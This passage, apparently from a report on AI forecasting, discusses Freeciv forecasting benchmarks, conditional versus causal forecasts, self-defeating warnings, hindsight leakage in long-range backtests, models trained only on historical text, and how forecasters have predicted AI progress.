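No one appears to have published a direct replication or a formal reply. The closest thing to a replication is *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), another Freeciv test, which includes newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all with reasoning switched on. It asked 11 models for the same five quantiles, 60 to 300 turns ahead, in up to 475 simulated worlds, and found no reversal. The correlation between general capability and accuracy was +0.84 in the main setting, +0.67 when the models saw the game from only one civilisation's point of view, and +0.92 in worlds with different rules. The best model's score was 37% of the way from simply extending the recent trend to a perfect forecast,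 so at least some newer models do more than extend the trend.

This is encouraging for the newer models, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the scoring removes much of what caused it. Li and colleagues converted treasury and population to logarithms, so the scores depend on the ratio between forecast and outcome. If the outcome is 600, a forecast of 30,000 scores no worse than a forecast of 11. They also limited how badly a model could score on any group of quantities in a single world, so one absurd forecast couldn't ruin its average. And they combined near and distant horizons, while the earlier reversal appeared only at the distant ones. Scoring the new forecasts in the original units, separately for each horizon, would test the earlier result much more closely.

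The two ways of scoring suit different decisions. Scoring on a log scale makes sense if overestimating an outbreak tenfold is about as bad as underestimating it tenfold. If every unnecessary bed costs the same amount, scoring in the original units is more appropriate, and the large CRPS penalty for a rare forecast of millions of cases is justified.

It is also unclear whether people would do better. In the human pilot by Lee and colleagues, ten members of the public answered 24 Freeciv questions. Their combined forecast had a normalised CRPS of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over all the available answers.

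## Forecasting the effects of a choice

A forecast of how many people will catch a disease allows for the health department's likely response. The department needs to know how many would catch it if schools closed, and how many if they stayed open. Most planning questions have this form, and a system that is very good at forecasting what will happen may still get them wrong.

Lee and colleagues distinguish three kinds of forecast. If Y is a rise in unemployment and X is a new government policy, they are:

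- the ordinary forecast P(Y), the probability that unemployment rises;
- the conditional forecast P(Y | X), the probability that it rises given that the government adopts the policy;
- the causal forecast P(Y | do(X)), the probability that it would rise if someone imposed the policy from outside, whatever reasons the government had for or against it.

The effect of the policy is the difference between P(Y | do(X)) and P(Y | do(not X)).

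Conditional forecasts are the right tool when the condition is a piece of news. A 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional forecasts from eight superforecasters to identify the earlier events that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The resulting questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Nobody was proposing to bring those events about. FutureSearch's customer guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, recommends a separate function when the customer controls the condition, such as which supplier to pick.

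### A helpful policy that looks harmful

Suppose a government is more likely to adopt a certain policy in a recession. All the figures are invented.

| | Recession | No recession |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this state of the economy | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the government adopts the policy | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that unemployment rises with the policy | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that unemployment rises without it | 60% | 10% |

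The policy helps in both columns. To get the conditional forecasts, start with how often the government adopts it:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

Recessions account for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of that 0.5, so there is an 80% chance of a recession when the government adopts the policy. By the same reasoning, there is a 20% chance of one when it does not. The conditional forecasts are therefore

with the policy: 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 41%

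without the policy: 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 20%

For the causal forecasts, the chance of a recession stays at 50% whichever option we impose, because the policy doesn't cause recessions:

with the policy: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 27.5%

without the policy: 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 35%

The policy lowers the risk of a rise in unemployment by 7.5 percentage points, but a minister who compared the conditional forecasts would think that it raised the risk by 21 points. This happens because a recession makes both the policy and a rise in unemployment more likely, a problem statisticians call confounding.

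The conditional forecasts themselves are sound. The ordinary forecast is 30.5%, and someone who hears that the government has adopted the policy should raise it to 41%, because adoption is evidence of a recession. A forecaster who gave 41% and 20% would be perfectly calibrated and would do well in a contest. Contests and markets can't easily correct the minister's mistake, because a market can pay out only on events that somebody can observe, as Astral Codex Ten points out.

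### Splitting a forecast over background variables

The two calculations use the same four probabilities of a rise in unemployment and differ only in how they weight them. If z stands for each possible state of the background, here recession or no recession, then

conditional forecast: P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z | X)

causal forecast: P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

Researchers at FRI told Astral Codex Ten about a possible remedy. The system lists the background variables that matter, forecasts the outcome of each option under every combination of them, and weights the forecasts by how likely each combination is. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, so comparing two options takes 2,048 outcome forecasts. An AI system could make that many, which no human team would do, but at the $8 that FutureSearch charged for one researched forecast, they would cost more than $16,000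 unless they shared research. At least one company already tries something like this, but Astral Codex Ten knows of no studies of how well it works.

The method assumes that the list includes everything that affects both the choice and the outcome. If it leaves out the recession, nine or ten other variables will help only to the extent that they indicate the recession. The list must also exclude anything that the policy changes. If the policy works by raising consumer spending and the system treats spending as a background variable, it will compare cases with equal spending and miss most of the policy's benefit.

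Even with the right list, the forecast for each combination has to be accurate. Governments seldom adopt this policy outside a recession, so there may be few past cases to base the 5% in the table on. Small errors matter too, because an effect is a difference between two forecasts. If the system puts the risk with the policy five points too high, at 32.5%, and the risk without it five points too low, at 30%, the policy looks harmful again. Each error adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. A system that was five points too high on both forecasts would have the same expected score in a contest, but its errors would cancel and it would get the effect exactly right.

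### Evidence from experiments and past policies

According to Astral Codex Ten, FRI tested models on conditional questions in about 2025, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, as if they didn't quite understand what a conditional was. FRI does not appear to have published the test, so this account is second-hand, and it doesn't give the size of the gap. The experts Astral Codex Ten interviewed in 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person. A new benchmark was on the way.

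The evidence is better for forecasts of experimental results. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked how large each effect would be. One question was how much a set of pricing schemes would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The models had no search tools, and Vivalt tested each one only on results first released after its reported training cutoff.

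The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions. If the standard deviation of people's earnings were £10,000, that would be an error of £530. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. For five of the six, the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained between 75% and 83%.

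These are causal forecasts because nearly all the studies were randomised. If a coin flip decided whether the government adopted the policy in the example, recessions would be equally common with and without it, so the conditional forecasts would match the causal ones, at 27.5% and 35%. Because randomisation removes the confounding before the model sees the question, the results show that models know a good deal about what interventions do, but not whether they can spot a confounder on their own.

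Vivalt's sample also somewhat favours the models, because it includes only studies with detailed plans and models tended to do better when the plans were longer. Some results may have leaked early through seminars or summaries, though the models still beat the average-effect benchmark after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers they had forecast best. The benchmarks are simple rules, so the study doesn't show whether an economist would have done better. A planner's policy may also differ from anything in an experiment. For example, a training scheme that helps 500 people find work could be much less effective if a government offers it to everyone, because the trainees would compete for the same jobs.

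Tests on published findings are harder to interpret. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 published field experiments. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested four models on 40 well-known policy evaluations, chosen partly because they had probably appeared in the models' training data. The models averaged 69% accuracy at identifying whether a policy had raised, lowered or not significantly changed the outcome. They averaged 39% on a famous study in which fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare led more of them to be late.

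Average accuracy on those questions was almost the same for obvious findings (68%) as for surprising ones (69%), although the paper attributes such failures to intuition. The wording of the prompt made much more difference. Accuracy was 72% with a plain question and 93% when the prompt asked the model to reason step by step about mechanisms and confounders. It fell to 34% when the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had had no effect. If a planner tells the model what her colleagues expect, it may therefore repeat their opinion.

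When a policy was not randomised, scoring forecasts of its effects requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) describes a test of this kind, based on five policy changes affecting Weibo Annotations, a fact-checking scheme on the Chinese social network Weibo. A statistical model fitted to activity before each change projects how activity would have continued without it. If actual activity was within 20% of the projection, the right answer is "stable", and otherwise it is "increase" or "decrease". Models and 12 people familiar with the scheme answered the same 40 questions. The design could work for many policies, but the answer key is an estimate and can be wrong. If a scandal broke in the same week as a policy change, the extra activity would be counted as an effect of the policy.

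Some work described as "counterfactual" or "what-if" doesn't test the effects of choices. The counterfactual worlds in *SocietyBench* (2026) are real events with the names and dates changed so that models can't recall what happened. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) presents a system that simulates how prediction markets would respond to hypothetical events, but notes that the contrast it measures is conditional and not truly counterfactual.

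### Replaying a game with one change

In a computer game, a researcher can see what happens both with and without a change. She copies a saved game, changes one thing in the copy, continues both games and compares the results. Because she makes the change herself, nothing in the game can have caused it, so there is no confounding.

Lee and colleagues tried this in Freeciv, the strategy game used for the forecasts of growth and collapse. They ran two pilots, which they describe as demonstrations. In one they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in the other they added 500 gold to its treasury. In both pilots, all nine models forecast slightly better when told of the change. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score of 0.169 normally and 0.165 when the question included a meaningless condition. With the switch to a republic, it scored 0.360, worse than answering 50%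 every time. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the model reacted to the change and not just to the word "if". It may have misjudged the effects of the change, or the altered game may have been harder to predict.

Li and colleagues built a much larger test with 11 kinds of change, including to treasuries, cities and attitudes between civilisations. They ran each suitable saved game unchanged, with the real change, and with a placebo change that should have made little or no difference. The models' predicted effects received a score of

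1 − (sum of errors in the predicted effects / sum of the sizes of the actual effects)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting no effect every time scores 0. If a change gives a civilisation two more cities and the model predicts five more, the error is 3 and the score is 1 − 3/2, or −0.5.

In the main setting, all 11 models scored below zero, so a planner would have estimated the effects better by assuming no effect. Claude Opus 5 came closest to zero, at −0.08, and nine models scored below −0.3. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but their forecasts shifted too much. Depending on the model, 17% to 35% of the predictions with the right direction were more than twice the actual effect. A model's average forecast shift after a placebo was 81% to 133% of its shift after a real change.

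Luck explains only part of this. Loading or editing a saved game can change the random numbers that follow, so two copies diverge even when the edit does nothing. Li and colleagues estimate that, with this noise, even a forecaster with complete knowledge of the game would score only about 0.39. But noise doesn't explain scores below zero, because a forecaster can always score zero by predicting no effect. Missing knowledge seems more important. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 alone and +0.13 with tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, but no comparable manual exists for an economy.

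Li and colleagues conclude that skill at ordinary forecasting does not reliably extend to predicting the effects of changes. GLM-5.3, for example, was the best at forecasting quantities but among the weaker models at predicting the direction of effects. The conclusion holds for direction, but the paper's scores for forecasting quantities and for predicting the size of effects have a correlation of about 0.7 across the 11 models. The better forecasters were generally better at predicting the size of effects, though still not good enough to be useful.

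A smaller experiment tested advice directly by having four models review the plans of another AI playing the game. Advice from Sol and Opus raised the player's score by 1.40 and 1.28 points compared with letting it review its own plan, while advice from Kimi K3, the best ordinary forecaster of the four, lowered it by 0.66. Yet Sol scored lowest overall of the four at predicting the effects of changes. Its strength was working out the civilisations' hidden traits and the hidden rules of the world, which may matter more to a player than estimating an effect precisely. Four advisers are too few to settle the question.

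It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to real decisions. Astral Codex Ten suggests that even if the real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting might be similar in both. Overall scores on Li and colleagues' test correlate with results on ForecastBench, Metaculus and a third real-world contest (0.79 to 0.95, on four to six models each). But those contests score ordinary forecasts, so the correlations don't show that skill at predicting effects transfers to the real world.

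There are also reasons to expect different results outside the game. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, while people facing a new tax look for ways around it. People also draw conclusions from real choices. If a government suddenly raises taxes, investors may infer that its finances are worse than they had thought, whereas the other players in Freeciv infer nothing from gold that appears in a saved game. Overreaction to trivial changes seems more likely to carry over, since it doesn't depend much on the rules of the game. A planner can easily check for it by including an irrelevant option among those she asks about.

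### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose an AI system forecasts a 70% chance that a city's reservoir will run dry by September. In response, the city council bans garden watering, which cuts the risk to 10%, and the reservoir doesn't run dry. The forecast receives a Brier penalty of 0.49, and people complain that the ban was pointless. But the forecast was right when the system made it, and it may have saved the city's water supply.

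Scoring can even reward a system for staying quiet. Suppose the council acts only on a forecast above 60%. If the system reports 70%, the council acts, the risk falls to 10%, and the expected Brier score is

0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.49 = 0.45

If it reports 60%, the council does nothing, the risk stays at 70%, and the expected score is

0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22

A published forecast above 60% leads the city to protect itself, which cuts the risk to 10%. Any other forecast leaves the risk at 70%. No single published number can therefore be correct. The system gets a better Brier score by forecasting 60% and leaving the city unprotected, because the Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. For example, a warning that a bank will fail can start a run on it.

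A better forecast gives two numbers, 70% without a ban and 10% with one. The council can then see what the ban would achieve, but the outcome will test only one of them. Collecting results from many cities doesn't fully solve this, because the no-ban forecasts could be scored only where councils imposed no ban. Some of those councils may have decided against one because they knew about a spare water source, which would confound the scores.

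A false alarm can look like a successful warning. In one of Li and colleagues' games, Sol recommended a tax rise to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the civilisation's research suffered. Replaying the game without the defences would show whether they had deterred anyone. The council can't replay the summer without its ban, but it can estimate how much water the ban saved. If the reservoir had less than that left at the end of the season, it would probably have run dry without the ban.

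## Forecasting decades ahead

Nobody can score a forecast for 2051 until 2051, and by then the AI system that made it will be long obsolete. Waiting also produces little data, because the years from 1999 to 2024 contain five separate five-year periods but only one 25-year period. Asking hundreds of questions about the same period doesn't fully make up for this, because a single war or invention can decide many of the answers at once. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give a shorter-term example, in which a system that guesses the winner of one presidential election and bases all its other political forecasts on that guess has an even chance of an excellent score.

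The most direct way round the wait is to score forecasts that people made decades ago.

### Experts' forecasts from 1988 and 1997

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts that Tetlock collected from two groups, in 1988 and 1997, for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 countries would test a nuclear bomb and declare itself a nuclear power. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible border changes, such as Quebec leaving Canada or Russia taking land from Ukraine. The 1988 group had 13 members, including four experts on nuclear weapons. The 1997 group had 34, including eleven experts on nuclear weapons and nine on borders. They spent only about a minute on each country.

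Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing quantities to give the forecasters a fair chance, and left out countries such as Iceland that would have made the test too easy. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions resolved yes. These are the average Brier scores over all three periods:

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 0.034 | 0.097 |
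| Other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Overall rate of change, given to every question | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |

Tetlock and colleagues also used a harder benchmark, the actual rate of change for each period, which nobody could have known in advance. A forecaster who knew that rate would have scored about 0.07 on the nuclear questions, and the experts easily beat that. When nuclear experts gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't just raising more alarms. Expertise made no significant difference on borders, where errors grew 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast. At 25 years the border forecasts scored about 0.15, only slightly better than the 0.17 for someone who knew the true rate.

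The nuclear result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and Pakistan tested its bombs in response to India's tests earlier the same year. The significance tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as independent evidence, which makes the experts' lead look more certain than it is.

The scores also reflect only one course of history. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. There was no such attack, so the experts scored better. If there had been one by 2007, the experts would have scored worse on their nuclear war forecasts, with 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues also found that the experts' lead in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons would have grown slightly if Iran had built a bomb, and would have shrunk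 but remained if several Middle Eastern countries had.

Tetlock and colleagues attribute the result to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The result is still good evidence against the view that forecasting 25 years ahead is always futile. It can't show how well people forecast things that change faster, such as technology, and the study tested no language models.

### Backtests and hindsight

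A researcher could test a language model over 25 years by asking it to forecast 2025 as if the year were 2000. But the model's training data includes text about the years in between. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which the answers leak into such tests, even over much shorter periods.

First, a model may have learned the outcomes in training, even if they came after its stated cutoff. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the end of the training data for one version of GPT-4o, and the model normally denied knowing about anything later. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its data ended in November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. They acknowledge that it may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's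 release. Neither precaution helps with a test that starts in 2000, because the model has been trained on data from later years.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem, because the model still has the knowledge. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), which describes models trained on old Polish text, contrasts this with a model that has no later knowledge to suppress. Suppose a well-informed person in 2000 would have put the chance of a severe banking crisis within ten years at 10%. A modern model told to ignore the 2008 crisis might give 30% because the knowledge still influences it, or 2% because it overcorrects, and we can't infer from either figure what it would have forecast without that knowledge.

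Search is another source of leakage. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020. An article on how the Electoral College works ranked high in the results, though it has little to do with that date except for the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Results for Wuhan from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. The pages may be old, but later events affect which ones the search engine shows. Older search methods avoid this problem but find less.

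The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher running a backtest in 2025 could include that question only because she had died, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model that knows the date of the test can work out the answer. Paleka and colleagues found similar flaws in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. The problem would be worse over decades. A researcher today who asked a model to forecast from 2000 would naturally ask about terrorism, smartphones and pandemics, and the topics alone would be a strong hint about what happened.

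Small leaks have a limited effect on short backtests. Bridgewater's *AIA Forecaster* had a Brier score of 0.1076 on ForecastBench questions from July 2024, which was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' score. Its baseline was OpenAI's o3, the best standard model whose training data did not contain the questions. Keeping the questions out of the training data does not prevent answers from leaking through search. But if the answers to 2% of the questions leaked, and the system would otherwise have done about as well on them as on the rest, its score would improve by only about 0.002. In a 25-year backtest of a modern model, the answers to nearly every important question would leak.

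### Models trained only on old text

A model whose training text contains nothing about the later period avoids most of these problems. The largest trained on historical text is talkie, described in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. It has 13 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from books, newspapers, patents and other texts published before the end of 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text up to 1913. Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. ChronoGPT, built to keep hindsight out of forecasting, has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then.

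Researchers check such models by measuring how improbable they find descriptions of events:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives to the text) / length of the text in bytes

An extra bit per byte means the model gave each byte, on average, half the probability. Talkie's developers tested it on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the New York Times. Surprise rose steeply for events after 1930, peaked in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise after the cutoff with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, while surprise for a modern model, Llama 3.1, was about the same for events from every period.

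These results show that the cutoffs mostly work. They are much weaker evidence about foresight, because descriptions of later events also contain later words. Kocur measured the effect of vocabulary separately in his Polish models and found that words from after 1918 took about 3.1 more bits per byte to encode than words of the period. A model could therefore assign a high probability to people reaching the moon one day and still assign a very low probability to a sentence about astronauts and NASA. The levelling-off is another reason to doubt that the results measure foresight, since more distant events should be harder to foresee.

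When asked whether there would be a second world war, Talkie predicted that there would not be, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Its answer also mentioned "smouldering animosities" in Europe and named China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, the year after Talkie's training text ends. The answer gives no probability, so it can't be scored. A forecaster who gave war a 30% chance in 1930 would also have called it unlikely, and that estimate might have been reasonable.

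Written answers are also a poor way to find out what these models know. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about how people wrote and reasoned between 1831 and 1930. Talkie ranked first among open models when scored on the probability it gave to authentic answers, but models trained on old text did much worse than commercial ones when they had to write their own answers. Talkie predicted that steamships in 2026 would cross from London to New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 took about half that time, so the mistake shows poor knowledge of its own period more than poor foresight. A better test would directly measure the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on many questions.

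Collections of old text can still contain later information. A 1925 book may have a preface from 1960, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. Talkie's developers say it picked up information about Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. They also used a modern Claude model to judge its answers in later training, which brings in modern habits. Luo and colleagues avoided this in TypewriterLM by taking the example answers for that stage from old documents.

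Size is a more serious limitation. On a set of easy school science questions, talkie scored 56% and TypewriterLM 43%, while a modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 77%. Guessing would score about 25%. Talkie's developers think they can collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as GPT-3.5. In 2024, much better models than GPT-3.5 did no better than the general public on ForecastBench. We would therefore learn very little about what GPT-6 Astra could do if a historical model at that level failed to forecast 1955 from 1930. We would learn more if it beat simple base rates, since a stronger model should do at least as well.

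Even then, there would be only one history to forecast. The 25 years after 1913 and the 25 years after 1930 overlap, and a model that underrates the risk of war would do badly in both, so they are not independent tests. ChronoGPT's yearly versions allow many short tests but only one 25-year test. Such tests may be most useful for comparing models of different sizes, to see whether larger models lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon lengthens.

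### Forecasts that contradict one another

Some errors in a long-range forecast are visible at once. Suppose an AI system gives these invented probabilities for a country's population in 2060:

- below 50 million: 40%
- from 50 to 60 million: 45%
- above 60 million: 35%
- above 70 million: 40%

The first three forecasts cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. A population above 70 million is also above 60 million, so the last probability can't be higher than the one before it. We can tell before 2060 that at least some of these forecasts are wrong.

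Such contradictions arise because systems usually answer each question separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to remove them from the forecasts of a GPT-5.1 system with search. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions covering the opposite outcome, a full set of alternatives, and a chain of broader and narrower versions. The GPT-5.1 system forecast all of them. Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model to read these forecasts and their reasoning together and then revise each forecast.

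On 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, this reduced the contradictions by 82–90%, depending on the type, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Simply averaging ten runs of the original system improved the score by 6.6%, so most of the gain in accuracy might have been possible with that simpler method. Without the reasoning, the gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

Another of their tests shows that consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. When they asked a language model without the special training to reconcile the forecasts, it removed every contradiction, but the Brier score got 4% worse. In the population example, a system that gives 1%, 1%, 98% and 97% for the four questions is perfectly consistent but could be very wrong, because infinitely many combinations of probabilities are logically consistent.

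It is safer to adjust the probabilities by the smallest amount that makes them consistent. If the system changes its forecasts of 35% and 40% to 37.5% each, the combined Brier penalty for the two questions falls whatever happens. But if the population stays below 60 million, the penalty for the first question alone rises from 0.123 to 0.141, so a planner who cares only about that question would be worse off.

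Consistency over time is particularly relevant to long-range forecasts. If an event has the same chance f of happening in every year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening within a century. If the yearly risk is constant, someone who gives an event a 20% chance over the next five years should give it 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who started at 10% or more usually raised their longer forecasts by less than a constant risk implies. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the yearly risk may fall. A planner can ask an AI system for forecasts over several periods and, if they imply a falling risk, ask why.

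### Whether colds will be halved by 2040

The forecast about the common cold that Astral Codex Ten bought from FutureSearch shows how much a customer can check today. The system based its 7% estimate on several things that would all have to go right. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work on vaccines have failed. The project's own plan puts products on the market in five to seven years or more, which leaves little time for final trials, approval and mass use. Many people also may not bother with a regular nasal spray to prevent a mild illness.

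A customer can check the sources for these claims now. She can also ask for the chance of halving by 2035, which must be no more than 7%, and the chance of a 25% reduction by 2040, which must be at least 7%. By the early 2030s she will know whether any of the products has passed a large trial.

The 7% itself is much harder to check. Suppose there are three steps, each with a 41% chance given the ones before, so the chance that all three succeed is 0.41³, or about 7%. If the true chance of each step is 55%, the result is about 17%, and if it is 28%, the result is about 2%. A modest error repeated at every step changes the result a lot, and there is no source that shows whether 41% was right.

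The outcome in 2040 will hardly settle which forecast was better either. If colds don't halve, a forecaster who gave halving a 1% chance will have put 99% on the actual outcome, and the AI system, which gave it 7%, will have put 93%. That would favour the first forecast by a ratio of only 1.06 to 1. The result may also be unclear. According to FutureSearch's system, America doesn't routinely count colds across its population, and the pandemic distorted the years anyone would use as a starting point. The human superforecaster whom Astral Codex Ten consulted also found the question's wording ambiguous.

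Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found many old forecasts too imprecise to score. Even when a forecast is precise, Open Philanthropy points out, a government may have stopped measuring the quantity by the time the forecast is due. A planner who wants to learn from a 2040 forecast needs to make sure somebody will still be collecting the data.

### Whether skill fades gradually

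One view is that forecasting skill fades steadily as the horizon lengthens, at a speed that depends on the subject. The study by Tetlock and colleagues supports this for forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders. Skill fades very slowly for some quantities, such as world population. A 1980 forecast in Open Philanthropy's collection put the population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. On this view, a system that forecasts well over one year and five years probably retains some skill at 25 years, at least on slow-moving subjects with well-understood causes.

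The opposing view is that long-range forecasting is a different activity from short-range forecasting. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, an essay on a forecasting tournament, compares the participants' long-range forecasts to opinion polls, because so many intermediate events could change the outcome. Experts interviewed for the Atlantic Council's *AI and the future* doubted that AI can reliably forecast world affairs at all, partly because world affairs depend on human decisions. That reason is too broad, because it would also apply to elections and wars, which AI systems now forecast about as well as people do.

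A better argument for the second view is that small errors in yearly probabilities grow over long periods. Suppose an alliance has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, but a forecaster thinks the chance is 1%. On a one-year question, her mistake adds 0.0001 to her expected Brier score, which is too little for any contest to detect. Over 25 years, the true chance of collapse is 40% and her forecast is 22%, so the same mistake adds about 0.03, roughly 300 times as much. Two systems that tie on one-year questions could therefore differ widely at 25 years. Accuracy could still fade gradually on average, but planners may not be able to tell from a short-range ranking which system to trust for the longer forecast.

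Averaging forecasts should help at any horizon. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, combining many people's forecasts improved accuracy most for 25-year forecasts, where a simple average did slightly better than a more complicated method. Averaging may help less with language models trained on much the same text, because they may share a mistaken view of the next few decades.

Some researchers would rely less on forecast probabilities. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the RAND Corporation recommend using forecasts to identify scenarios worth preparing for, and choosing plans that can change as evidence arrives. Their subject was forecasts of advanced AI, but the advice applies to other long-range plans. Planners who follow it still need probabilities, because they can't prepare for every plausible scenario, but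 those probabilities can be less precise.

For example, a city building a sea wall could pay extra now for foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall later. Like the company considering a second supplier, the city needs to know only whether faster sea-level rise is likely enough to justify the extra cost.

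## Forecasting the progress of AI

Anyone who funds AI safety research or writes laws about AI needs some idea of how fast the technology will improve. Forecasters with good records on elections and wars have predicted AI progress badly, mostly by underestimating its speed. An AI system that forecasts as well as they do on other subjects may also underestimate it.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 FRI asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including AI. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve. It includes the probabilities that each group had given to four things AI went on to achieve:

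| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the AI results.

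The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, but the experts were less wrong about AI. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, people who study AI have also predicted its course better than superforecasters have.

### Later forecasts, including some that were too high

FRI now runs a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time FRI published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

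That miss is smaller than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the experts had expected about two. According to a note below FRI's post, earlier models had solved three different problems between them, though none had solved more than one. The experts were also forecasting the best score by any model, which a lucky run can determine when there are so few problems and so many models.

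People have also underestimated how soon AI would forecast well. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters on Metaculus estimated during the site's summer 2026 Cup that there was a 15% chance that a bot would win, and one did.

A less selective sample comes from a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most worked or studied in the field, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

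| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
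| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group's forecasts were nearly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. It underestimated revenue the most, and it expected about three times as much public concern as there was.

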